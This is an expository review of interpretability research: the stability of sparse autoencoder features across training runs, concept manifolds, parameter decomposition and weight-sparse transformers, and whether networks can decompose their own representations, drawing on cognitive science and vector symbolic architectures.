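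### Training again with a different seed

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can test whether it finds a unique set of features by training it twice and changing only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of two autoencoders trained this way one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

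In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The figure was 42% for Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 latents. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any other run. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions, including a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

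Too little training data explains part of this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a close match rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was close to the reference's much earlier, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents have stopped changing. More data did not reliably reduce absorption.

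Even very long training doesn't remove the disagreement, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and classed a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share first fell and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. It also depended heavily on the design:

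| Design | Active latents | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable answers, though every run could still be learning the same compounds.

Masking unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than masking stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they fired. The unstable latents often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

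Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which description scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. This suggests that stable latents reflect something the network learned. Peng and colleagues' results also support this interpretation. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

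The unstable latents changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with toy data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has only two dimensions, so many different sets of latents can describe it about equally well. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents were much less confined, spanning roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so this may be only part of the explanation.

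### Concepts that form a curve

Runs would also be expected to disagree if a concept has no separate parts to find. Temperatures, years and colours vary continuously, and a network may store their values along a curve or surface, known as a concept manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly and predictably. They did this without an autoencoder, so the result is about the network itself.

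Their theory describes an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, such as a particular temperature, and fᵢ converts it into a vector. If every manifold is a straight line from the origin, this reduces to the usual sum of feature directions.

An autoencoder can represent a manifold in three ways. In compact capture, the same few latents are active everywhere on it, and their strengths give the position, like coordinates. In shattering, each latent covers its own small piece and hardly overlaps with the others. In dilution, which lies between these two, many partly redundant latents cover overlapping stretches.

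The L1 penalty favours shattering for the same reason that it favours "red triangle". If the days of the week lie on a circle, a single latent pointing straight at Tuesday incurs a smaller penalty than a combination of latents that would work for all seven days. Giving each day its own latent therefore reduces the penalty, if the dictionary has room.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs, including Matryoshka, on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that rebuilding a manifold took, on average, many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of temperature, where one latent covers cold weather and another extreme heat. Both labels are accurate,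 but neither latent represents temperature as a whole. The manifold is part of the network, but how it is divided among latents depends on the autoencoder.

This could explain why runs with different seeds give different results, since one curve can be divided in many equally good ways. It could also explain why steering with one latent is often unreliable. Steering moves the activation in a straight line, which soon leaves the curve, and the activation may end up at a point that doesn't correspond to any temperature.

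To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures how much two latents directly affect each other's chances of firing, given the rest. J is positive for latents that act as coordinates for one manifold, because they fire together, and negative for latents like those for Monday and Tuesday, which tend not to fire together. A large positive or negative J is a reason to put two latents in the same group. Similarity of direction is a poor guide to grouping, because latents for neighbouring pieces of a manifold needn't point the same way.

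In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising values separated the groups clearly, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. When run on a whole dictionary without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Nine latents is a very small sample, and avoidance is hard to detect for rare latents. If two latents each fire on one token in a thousand, they would fire together by chance only once in a million tokens, so it takes a lot of text to show that they do so less often. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround until there are methods that search for manifolds directly.

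### Does a useful description have to be unique?

Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the network's true features. On this view, researchers can use a small dictionary for broad topics and a large one for individual chemical elements. Peng and colleagues are more hopeful that larger dictionaries, with the right sparsity, will keep uncovering a fixed set of atoms. As a practical compromise, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable and explained nearly as much variance.

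How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. One good latent is enough to steer a model or find examples of a topic, even if another run would have produced a different one. Explaining how the model reaches an answer requires the parts that its later layers use, and these may differ between circuits. For instance, some circuits might use whole animals and others only their attributes. Many researchers hoped dictionaries could show that a model has no feature for some dangerous behaviour. This is the most demanding claim because it requires a complete list of features, and none of these studies shows that any dictionary is complete.

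## Do all of a model's circuits use the same parts?

Dictionary methods assume that an activation is the sum of its features. This goes beyond the idea that features are directions, because later layers can read a feature's strength along some direction even if the activation isn't the sum of all the features they read. In a counterexample by Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, a model has 1,050 such features, and no dictionary can list them all at the strengths the model's circuits use.

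### Animals and attributes

Suppose a language model has features for 1,000 animals and stores them in a 50-dimensional part of its activations. The 50 dimensions are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's direction is a particular combination of them. Some circuits read the direction for "elephant", for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read a single attribute. A circuit that connects furry animals with allergies reads furriness, and a circuit about houses or economies may read the same direction for size that the animal features use.

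With only two attributes, size and furriness, "elephant" might have the direction (0.8, −0.6), meaning large and not furry. A text about an elephant then has the activation (0.8, −0.6), which has two complete descriptions:

- in animals, 1 × elephant
- in attributes, 0.8 × size − 0.6 × furriness

Each description gives numbers that some circuit uses. The elephant circuit reads 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, and the size circuit reads 0.8. But adding the two descriptions gives (1.6, −1.2), twice the activation. Halving every strength fixes the sum, but the dictionary then lists elephant at 0.5 and size at 0.4, while the circuits still read 1 and 0.8. The elephant circuit would appear to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the attributes.

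In the full example, if a researcher chooses the 1,000 animals as parts, the elephant circuits are easy to follow, but the size circuit has a small connection to every animal. If the researcher chooses the 50 attributes instead, the size circuit becomes simple, but each elephant circuit has about 50 connections. Using all 1,050 at half strength makes both kinds of circuit look complicated. Training a better sparse autoencoder wouldn't help, because no set of strengths can match what both kinds of circuit read and still add up to the activation.

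Either list is enough for someone who only wants to know which concepts are present, and one can recover the effect of size by adding up the effects of all the animals. But this requires knowing which sums the circuits compute, and researchers wanted to learn that from the dictionary. The neurons are also a complete description if one works out the right sums afterwards.

### Is "elephant" only a bundle of attributes?

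One objection is that the attributes are the only basic units here. On this view, "elephant" contains nothing beyond its attributes, so listing it separately is the same mistake as giving "red triangle" its own latent. A real elephant feature should combine freely with any attribute. If being large is part of what makes an activation an elephant, a tiny elephant should be less of an elephant.

In the two-dimensional example, subtracting 1 from the size gives (−0.2, −0.6), and the elephant reading falls from 1 to 0.2. But with 50 dimensions, the elephant direction has a component of only about 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 along a typical attribute. Subtracting 1 from the size then lowers the elephant reading from 1 to 0.86 and the size reading from 0.14 to −0.86. The elephant circuits still detect an elephant, and the size circuits detect something small. The model could also give tiny elephants their own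 direction, as if they were another species.

This reply has limits. Changing about seven attributes could cancel the elephant reading completely if every change lowered it, although ordinary superposition also allows only a few active features at a time. A more serious problem is that an elephant and a rabbit with the same 50 attributes would have identical activations. Adding 50 more dimensions that hold an arbitrary label for each animal would avoid this. Bushnaq expects the original problem to remain in this version, but that seems to depend on what the circuits read. One dictionary of labels and attributes would describe everything neatly if the elephant circuits read only the label, but not if they read the whole elephant direction.

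Calling the attributes basic therefore doesn't tell us which parts the circuits use. The example proves only that a model could lack a single correct dictionary. Whether language models lack one is an empirical question. Both descriptions fit the activations perfectly, so the evidence has to come from what the model does with the activations, which depends on its weights.

### Decomposing the weights

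Suppose the next layer of the two-attribute model has a weight matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0). The first row reads off the value of "elephant" and the second reads off the value of "size". For the elephant text, the layer outputs (1, 0.8), which is correct for both. This matrix is the sum of two others, each with one of the rows and zeros elsewhere. These two parts read overlapping directions, but nothing is counted twice, because the matrices have to add up, not the features.

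Parameter decomposition searches for parts like these. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little of the network as possible.

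Simplicity here means low rank. A matrix of rank one has the form uvᵀ, so it reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. Matrices of higher rank read and write more directions. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network would count as a single component that is always in use.

The method trains a set of candidate components to meet all three requirements at once. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the k most important. Training reduces the difference between this output and the original network's output, the rank of the components, and any gap between the components' sum and the original weights.

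This approach also suggests a different definition of a feature, as a property of the input that activates a particular component. Under this definition, a network would have a "cat or car" feature only if it had machinery for that combination. Braun and colleagues apply the same idea to the "Einstein" latent, whose direction partly overlaps with physics. They suggest the overlap exists because the network applies its physics circuits to activations in the "Einstein" direction.

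### Results on toy models

The first test was the toy model of superposition, including the pentagon network with five features in two dimensions. It seems clear that this network should have five components, one for each column of its matrix W, because it needs each column only when the matching feature is present. Standard ways of factoring a matrix can find at most two components, because W has rank two.

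The attribution-based method found all five, but they were about 11% too short. It was also very sensitive to its settings, especially k, and expensive, because every component was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the components with rank-one "subcomponents", each within a single weight matrix, and replaced the gradients with random ablation. A small network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

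m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and fully present. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same and penalises high values of g, so a subcomponent should keep a high score only if the network needs it.

The random amounts matter because two subcomponents can cancel each other out. Removing both would change nothing, which would make them look unimportant, but removing only one would change the output. In the table, a direction match of 1 means that the recovered columns point exactly the right way, and a length ratio of 1 means that they have the right size:

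| Toy model | Method | Direction match | Length ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.010 |

One variant of the pentagon network had an extra matrix in the middle that passed on the two hidden numbers unchanged. The stochastic method could use up to 20 subcomponents for each matrix but used only five for the features and two for the extra matrix. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

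A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Every neuron served several inputs, so listing the neurons would not separate the 100 computations. Both methods found 100 parts in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one for each input. The attribution-based method also worked when the 50 neurons were split between two layers, although more of the parts it found mixed two inputs.

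The two methods gave different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the residual stream. The attribution-based method divided it into about 100 components. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, which makes them one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong because of a poor choice of k. But the stochastic method also split this matrix into about 100 parts when the penalty on importance was too high. So a researcher's settings can change the parts in parameter decomposition too, although in this case the bad setting also gave a worse match to the network's output.

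### A language model in 10,000 pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, which exclude the token vectors, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were still in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

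The new method makes two main changes. It searches for the combination of ablations that does the most damage, in addition to using random ablations, and it penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs. The researchers had noticed that a single rank-one matrix sometimes did two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was positive and another when it was negative, much like the two poles of a neuron.

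The method seems to avoid the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. A narrow, artificial subcomponent would have to be harmless on every input where the method marks it as unimportant, even when partly switched on, and this requirement is hard to meet.

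Some subcomponents span several parts of the model's architecture. One pair in the second attention layer, for example, produced much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. The same layer also has a narrow subcomponent and a broader one that overlap, a little like the animals and attributes. The narrow one responds to "it", the broader one responds to "there", "here" and "it", and both work with the same third subcomponent to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is".

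Circuits for similar sentences can share most of their parts and still differ in the ones that determine the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model "The princess lost" and found a circuit of 150 subcomponents behind its top prediction, "her", which had a probability of 0.586. The strongest pathway carried the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the second used the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. The circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents and shared 95 of them with the first, including the pathway from the verb but not the subcomponents that carried the information about being female.

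A much smaller circuit, with only six subcomponents active, raised the probability of "her" in the princess sentence to 0.895, well above the full model's. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents were enough to produce the answer, but they couldn't suppress the pathways that favour other words. Under the same test, the circuit of 150 still gave "her" a probability of 0.443. Researchers should therefore be cautious about any small circuit tested only by fixing the rest of the network at zero or at its average.

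The full decomposition has the same weakness. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Searching for damaging ablations for 20 steps changed the model's predictions moderately, but searching for 160 or more left them almost unrelated to the original ones. So some subcomponents marked as unimportant can matter a great deal in combination. The researchers don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack, because a long enough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference, but they want theirs to be more robust.

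The researchers also tried to edit the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model would predict the surprised face ":o" instead. The edit worked but had side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples caused fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on ten examples caused fewer in nearby text and more elsewhere. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for them, so other edits may be harder.

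These subcomponents are arguably more a part of the model than a sparse autoencoder's latents are, because they add up to the model's own weights. But the model doesn't identify which subcomponents matter for a given input. It runs all of its weights on every input, and a separate transformer is trained to predict which subcomponents matter.

### Training with mostly zero weights

A different approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

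The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

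The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so even in a circuit this small, the parts aren't exclusive to one task.

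Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. In a long list, the same brackets make up a smaller share of the tokens, so the average can fall below the threshold, which would make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full sparse model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size alone.

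The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

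It is also unclear how well the small circuits describe what the sparse models do. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' computations. Gao and colleagues call fixing the parts outside a circuit at their averages an imperfect test, and the six-part circuit for "her" shows how misleading this general kind of test can be.

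In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time instead of choosing tasks. They found the places in ordinary text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To check the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired, then checked that restoring it everywhere else repaired little. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of the second model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short rule.

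Even if sparse models were fully understood, ordinary models might work differently. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In one test, the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model was small, with four layers, and the researchers picked the signals for both tests by hand.

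## What would count as a model splitting its own internal units?

Sparse autoencoders, parameter decomposition and the other methods described so far take a network apart from outside. Whether a network can also take itself apart depends on what "splitting" means, and the word could refer to at least four abilities.

### Four abilities

Take the "elephant" direction from the example with two attributes, (0.8, −0.6), where the first number is size and the second is furriness.

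*Using a part* means a circuit responds to the size and not to the rest. Transformers do this constantly, because every neuron first computes weighted sums of the residual stream.

*Making a part available* means that many different computations can use the size. A readable direction is not enough, because a later layer could read the size only if it had the right weights, and a researcher who trains a probe supplies those weights. The part is available to the model only if the model's existing circuits can use it.

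*Reporting a part* means putting it into words that change when the part changes.

A model can *divide a chunk on request* if it can take "elephant" as a whole, produce its size and furriness as separate items, and recombine them, for instance by giving a rabbit the size of an elephant.

Each ability needs its own test, and each test can give a false positive:

| Ability | Test | Possible false positive |
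| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a part | Change only the size in the activation and see whether an answer about size changes | The change disturbs other features too |
| Making it available | Swap in a mouse's size and see whether answers to several unrelated questions change, including new ones | The change turns the whole animal into a mouse |
| Reporting it | Change the size without changing the text and see whether the report follows | The model recalls that elephants are large |
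| Dividing on request | Have the model exchange parts between unfamiliar chunks, then disable the supposed operation and see whether only this fails | The model has memorised the parts of each chunk |

Dividing a unit into its parts on request clearly counts as native decomposition. Using one part doesn't, because a neuron that reads size, for example, passes on one number and leaves everything else mixed. Reporting a part is neither sufficient nor necessary, since a model could have a dedicated circuit for describing one attribute, and a system without language could still divide its units.

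Availability is the borderline case. If a network has stored size along its own direction from the start, with circuits that use it, the network hasn't split anything. But if a step takes in a mixture and the parts become available only after it, that step is a modest form of native decomposition. Researchers could check this by running the swap test before and after the step.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge to it

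The question is older than language models. *The Cognizer's Innards* (Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, 1993) asked whether neural networks could recode a skill they had already learned into a form whose parts they could handle separately. Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, had proposed that children do this once they have learned a procedure that works. She called it representational redescription.

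Abrahamsen's *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (1993) illustrates the theory with an imaginary child who learns to draw a person. At first she can only run through the whole routine. Later, when someone asks for "a man that does not exist", she leaves out a leg. Later still, she swaps an arm and a leg. In the theory, knowledge at level I can be used only by running the procedure. Its parts become explicit and available at level E1, but the child can't talk about them until level E+.

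Children's mistakes can show that they have separated two meanings of a word. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, recounts an example from French, where "un" means both "a" and "one". A child who already uses the word correctly may, for a while, say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief" and keep "un mouchoir" for "a handkerchief".

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought the standard networks of their day never got past level I. *Learning and Labeling* (Dennett, 1993) quotes their description of what such a network learns as "knowledge in the system" but not yet "knowledge to the system". Holding everything about a subject in the same weights makes distributed storage useful, but it also causes this limitation, because it is hard to use one aspect of that knowledge without the others.

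They suggested a possible remedy based on a 1989 technique by Mozer and Smolensky, which removes the least relevant units from a trained network. If one pruned a copy this way, the original could keep performing its task while the smaller copy was used for new ones. Abrahamsen considered this potentially their most important suggestion, but had struggled with a similar idea because it was unclear how much of a network to copy. Pruning also makes a network smaller without dividing it.

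Abrahamsen also offered a simpler explanation of the drawings. The child already has concepts such as "leg" and "arm", and may learn to use them to find where one part of her drawing routine ends and the next begins, without recoding the routine. Similarly, a language model that lists an elephant's attributes may be recalling facts about elephants rather than taking apart an activation, so the test for division needs unfamiliar chunks.

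Clark and Karmiloff-Smith saw language as a product of redescription, while Dennett suspected that redescription depends on learning a language. A toddler who hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may repeat the words before understanding them. The familiar sounds then act as labels, which the child can store, compare and think about later. If Dennett is right, something like reporting comes before availability. Language models have a version of this, because every word they produce becomes an input to their later steps. Once a model has written "large", it can use the elephant's size in new ways, but it is then reading its own text rather than splitting the original activation.

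In 2021 McClelland still agreed that standard networks don't manipulate their own knowledge. He described work with Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activations in one network set the connection weights of another, so that the pattern stood for a whole skill. A network could then learn to transform these patterns. After learning to turn winning strategies into losing ones for some games, it could do the same for other games. This made a skill available for further computation, but McClelland pointed out that Lampinen, not the network, had started the process.

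### How people break up chunks

Research on human problem solving offers a more direct comparison. People group things they often see together into chunks, which usually helps but sometimes hides a solution. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) proposed that people who get stuck on a problem may break a chunk into its components, and that tight chunks are harder to break up than loose ones. A chunk is loose if its parts are meaningful in themselves, like the V, I and I in the Roman numeral VII, and tight if they aren't, like the two sticks that form a V.

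They tested this with false equations made of matchsticks, which people had to correct by moving one stick. To correct VI = VII + I, the solver moves an I from the VII to the VI, giving VII = VI + I. To correct XI = III + III, the solver shifts one stick of the X to make a V, giving VI = III + III. Both solutions change only the values of numerals, but the second requires the solver to see an X as two sticks.

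Twenty students solved two blocks of six problems each, with up to five minutes per problem:

| Chunks to break up | Median time, first block | Median time, second block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loose, such as VII | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Tight, such as X | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |

A second experiment with 38 people and new problems gave a similar difference, 43 seconds versus 104. A later study by Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich used problems that took two moves to solve, and also found that difficulty depended mainly on how much people had to change their representation of the problem.

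Knoblich and colleagues had predicted the improvement in the second block, because they expected a chunk to stay decomposed once someone had broken it up. General practice can't explain the improvement, since times for loose chunks hardly changed. But the experimenters gave people the answer whenever time ran out, so some may have remembered that an X can become a V.

The experiment suggests two changes to the tests for networks. First, the definition of splitting a unit shouldn't require a network to do it on request, though a request is a convenient way to trigger it. Knoblich and colleagues don't claim that people break up chunks voluntarily. They describe it as one of the mind's responses to repeated failure, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought redescription followed success. It would be unfair to demand more control from a network than people have. Second, researchers should test tight chunks,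 because a network may already have separate features for the parts of a loose one.

The comparison is limited because people could look at the matchsticks on the screen again and group them differently, while a network that splits an activation may have only the activation to work from. Tokens are a natural test case because a model receives a word as one vector rather than as a series of letters.

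### An operation built for the purpose

In some artificial systems, taking a unit apart is an explicit step. Vector symbolic architectures represent each item by a long vector, often of random +1s and −1s, and combine two items by multiplying their vectors entry by entry. This is called binding. With only four entries, take

a = (1, −1, 1, 1)

b = (1, 1, −1, 1)

Their product is s = (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying s by a gives (1, 1, −1, 1), which is b. This works because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, so multiplying b by a twice leaves b unchanged. Recovering one factor this way is called unbinding.

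Binding makes its parts harder to detect than superposition does. The sum a + b is (2, 0, 0, 2), and its dot product with a is 4, the same as a's dot product with itself, so a weighted sum can detect a. But the product of two long random vectors is nearly perpendicular to both, and no fixed weighted sum can detect either. The four-entry vectors here are too short to show this. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as weighted sums, so it would probably give each bound pair its own latent instead of finding the two factors.

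Unbinding is easy if one factor is known. If neither is, there may be a great many combinations to try. *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) gives the example of 100 candidates for each of two factors, which makes 10,000 pairs. Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, introduced a network that searches without testing each pair separately. For two factors, it repeats these updates:

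x̂ ← g(XXᵀ(s ⊙ ŷ))

ŷ ← g(YYᵀ(s ⊙ x̂))

⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, x̂ and ŷ are the current guesses, and the columns of X and Y are the candidates. Each update unbinds one guess from s and compares the result with every candidate for the other factor. It then sums those candidates, weighted by how well they match, and g turns each entry of the sum into +1 or −1.

Suppose the candidates for the first factor are a and c = (−1, −1, 1, 1), and those for the second are b and d = (1, 1, 1, −1). The network's first guess for the second factor is the sum of its candidates, ŷ = b + d = (2, 2, 0, 0). Multiplying this by s gives (2, −2, 0, 0), which has a dot product of 4 with a and 0 with c. The new guess for the first factor is therefore a, and unbinding a from s gives b.

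Longer lists need more rounds, because the wrong combinations add noise to every guess. The noise falls as the guesses improve, and they usually settle on the answer. This isn't guaranteed, but Frady and colleagues report that the network finds the right factors with high probability as long as the number of combinations is within its capacity. That capacity grows with the square of the vector's length. A companion paper, *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (2019), examines the capacity in detail and reports that it was nearly 100 times that of the alternatives.

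In one demonstration, a vector with 500 entries represented a picture of up to three coloured digits. Each digit was a product of four factors (its shape, colour, and vertical and horizontal position), and the picture's vector was the sum of these products. About 250 million scenes were possible. In one scene, the resonator network first found a pink 3 at the top right. The program then subtracted that digit from the vector and ran the network again, and it found a red 8.

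This is division in the full sense, because the parts come out separately and the system can multiply them into new combinations. But its designers supplied the lists of candidates and the number of factors in advance, and they trained another network on 100,000 images to produce vectors of the right form. A language model would have to learn all of this from text.

Slot attention leaves more to training. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) describes a module that receives one vector for each location in an image and returns a small set of vectors called slots, which start out random. In each of three rounds, every location divides its attention among the slots, with weights that add up to 1, so the slots compete for it. Each slot then updates from an average of the locations, weighted by the attention they gave it. The system was trained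 only to reconstruct images, but it learned to assign different objects to different slots. On rendered scenes of simple objects, its grouping scored 98.8% on a measure of agreement with the true objects, compared with 60.4% when an ordinary MLP replaced the module.

Slot attention outputs a list of parts, but it sorts many vectors into groups rather than splitting one vector into factors. *When Slots Compete* (2026) reports that this sorting can leave several slots representing the same object, and adds a step that merges slots whose attention overlaps.

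### What a standard transformer has instead

In a standard transformer, MLP layers and attention heads read directions learned in training, but each adds only a single vector to the residual stream at each position, so no layer is built to return a list of parts.

In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2025) interprets attention as an approximate form of unbinding. If a text says where several people live, including that Alice lives in Paris, an attention head can use "Alice" as a cue to retrieve "Paris". But the head chooses among positions, and what it retrieves may still be a mixture. Dhayalkar also notes that cues can overlap and that attention may spread over many positions, which blurs the result. The paper proposes adding heads designed for binding and unbinding.

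A transformer does have the ingredients for such an operation, however. Several heads or neurons can write to separate directions, so their combined output could serve as a list. The gated neurons in recent models can also multiply exactly. Suppose one neuron has the gate input p and the other input q, and a second neuron has −p and −q. If σ is SiLU, which multiplies p by a number between 0 and 1, their activations add up to

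σ(p) × q + σ(−p) × (−q) = pq

With p = 3 and q = 2, the two activations are 5.7 and 0.3, which add up to 6. Leaving aside the rescaling step, an MLP layer could therefore use two neurons per entry to unbind two vectors stored in the residual stream.

The layers can also carry out repeated steps. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) shows how each pair of attention and MLP layers could perform one round of an algorithm for sparse recovery, the problem of finding a few hidden values that explain a set of measurements. Sparse autoencoders address a closely related problem. But the measurements in the paper are part of the input, so the transformer is solving a problem it was given rather than taking apart its own activations.

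These constructions show what a model's weights could do, but whether a model learns to do it depends on training. A general splitting operation would be most useful if a model often needed parts in new combinations. If the same few parts were enough, separate circuits for reading them would probably be simpler to learn.

Training can give vision transformers abilities that nobody built in. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models, which have no slots, represent which patches of an image belong to the same object. A probe that compared the activations of two patches was right 90.2% of the time for one model, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". The probe was right only 76.3% of the time for a vision transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images, so a transformer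 architecture alone doesn't determine the result. Removing the signal made the model perform worse, which suggests that the model uses it.

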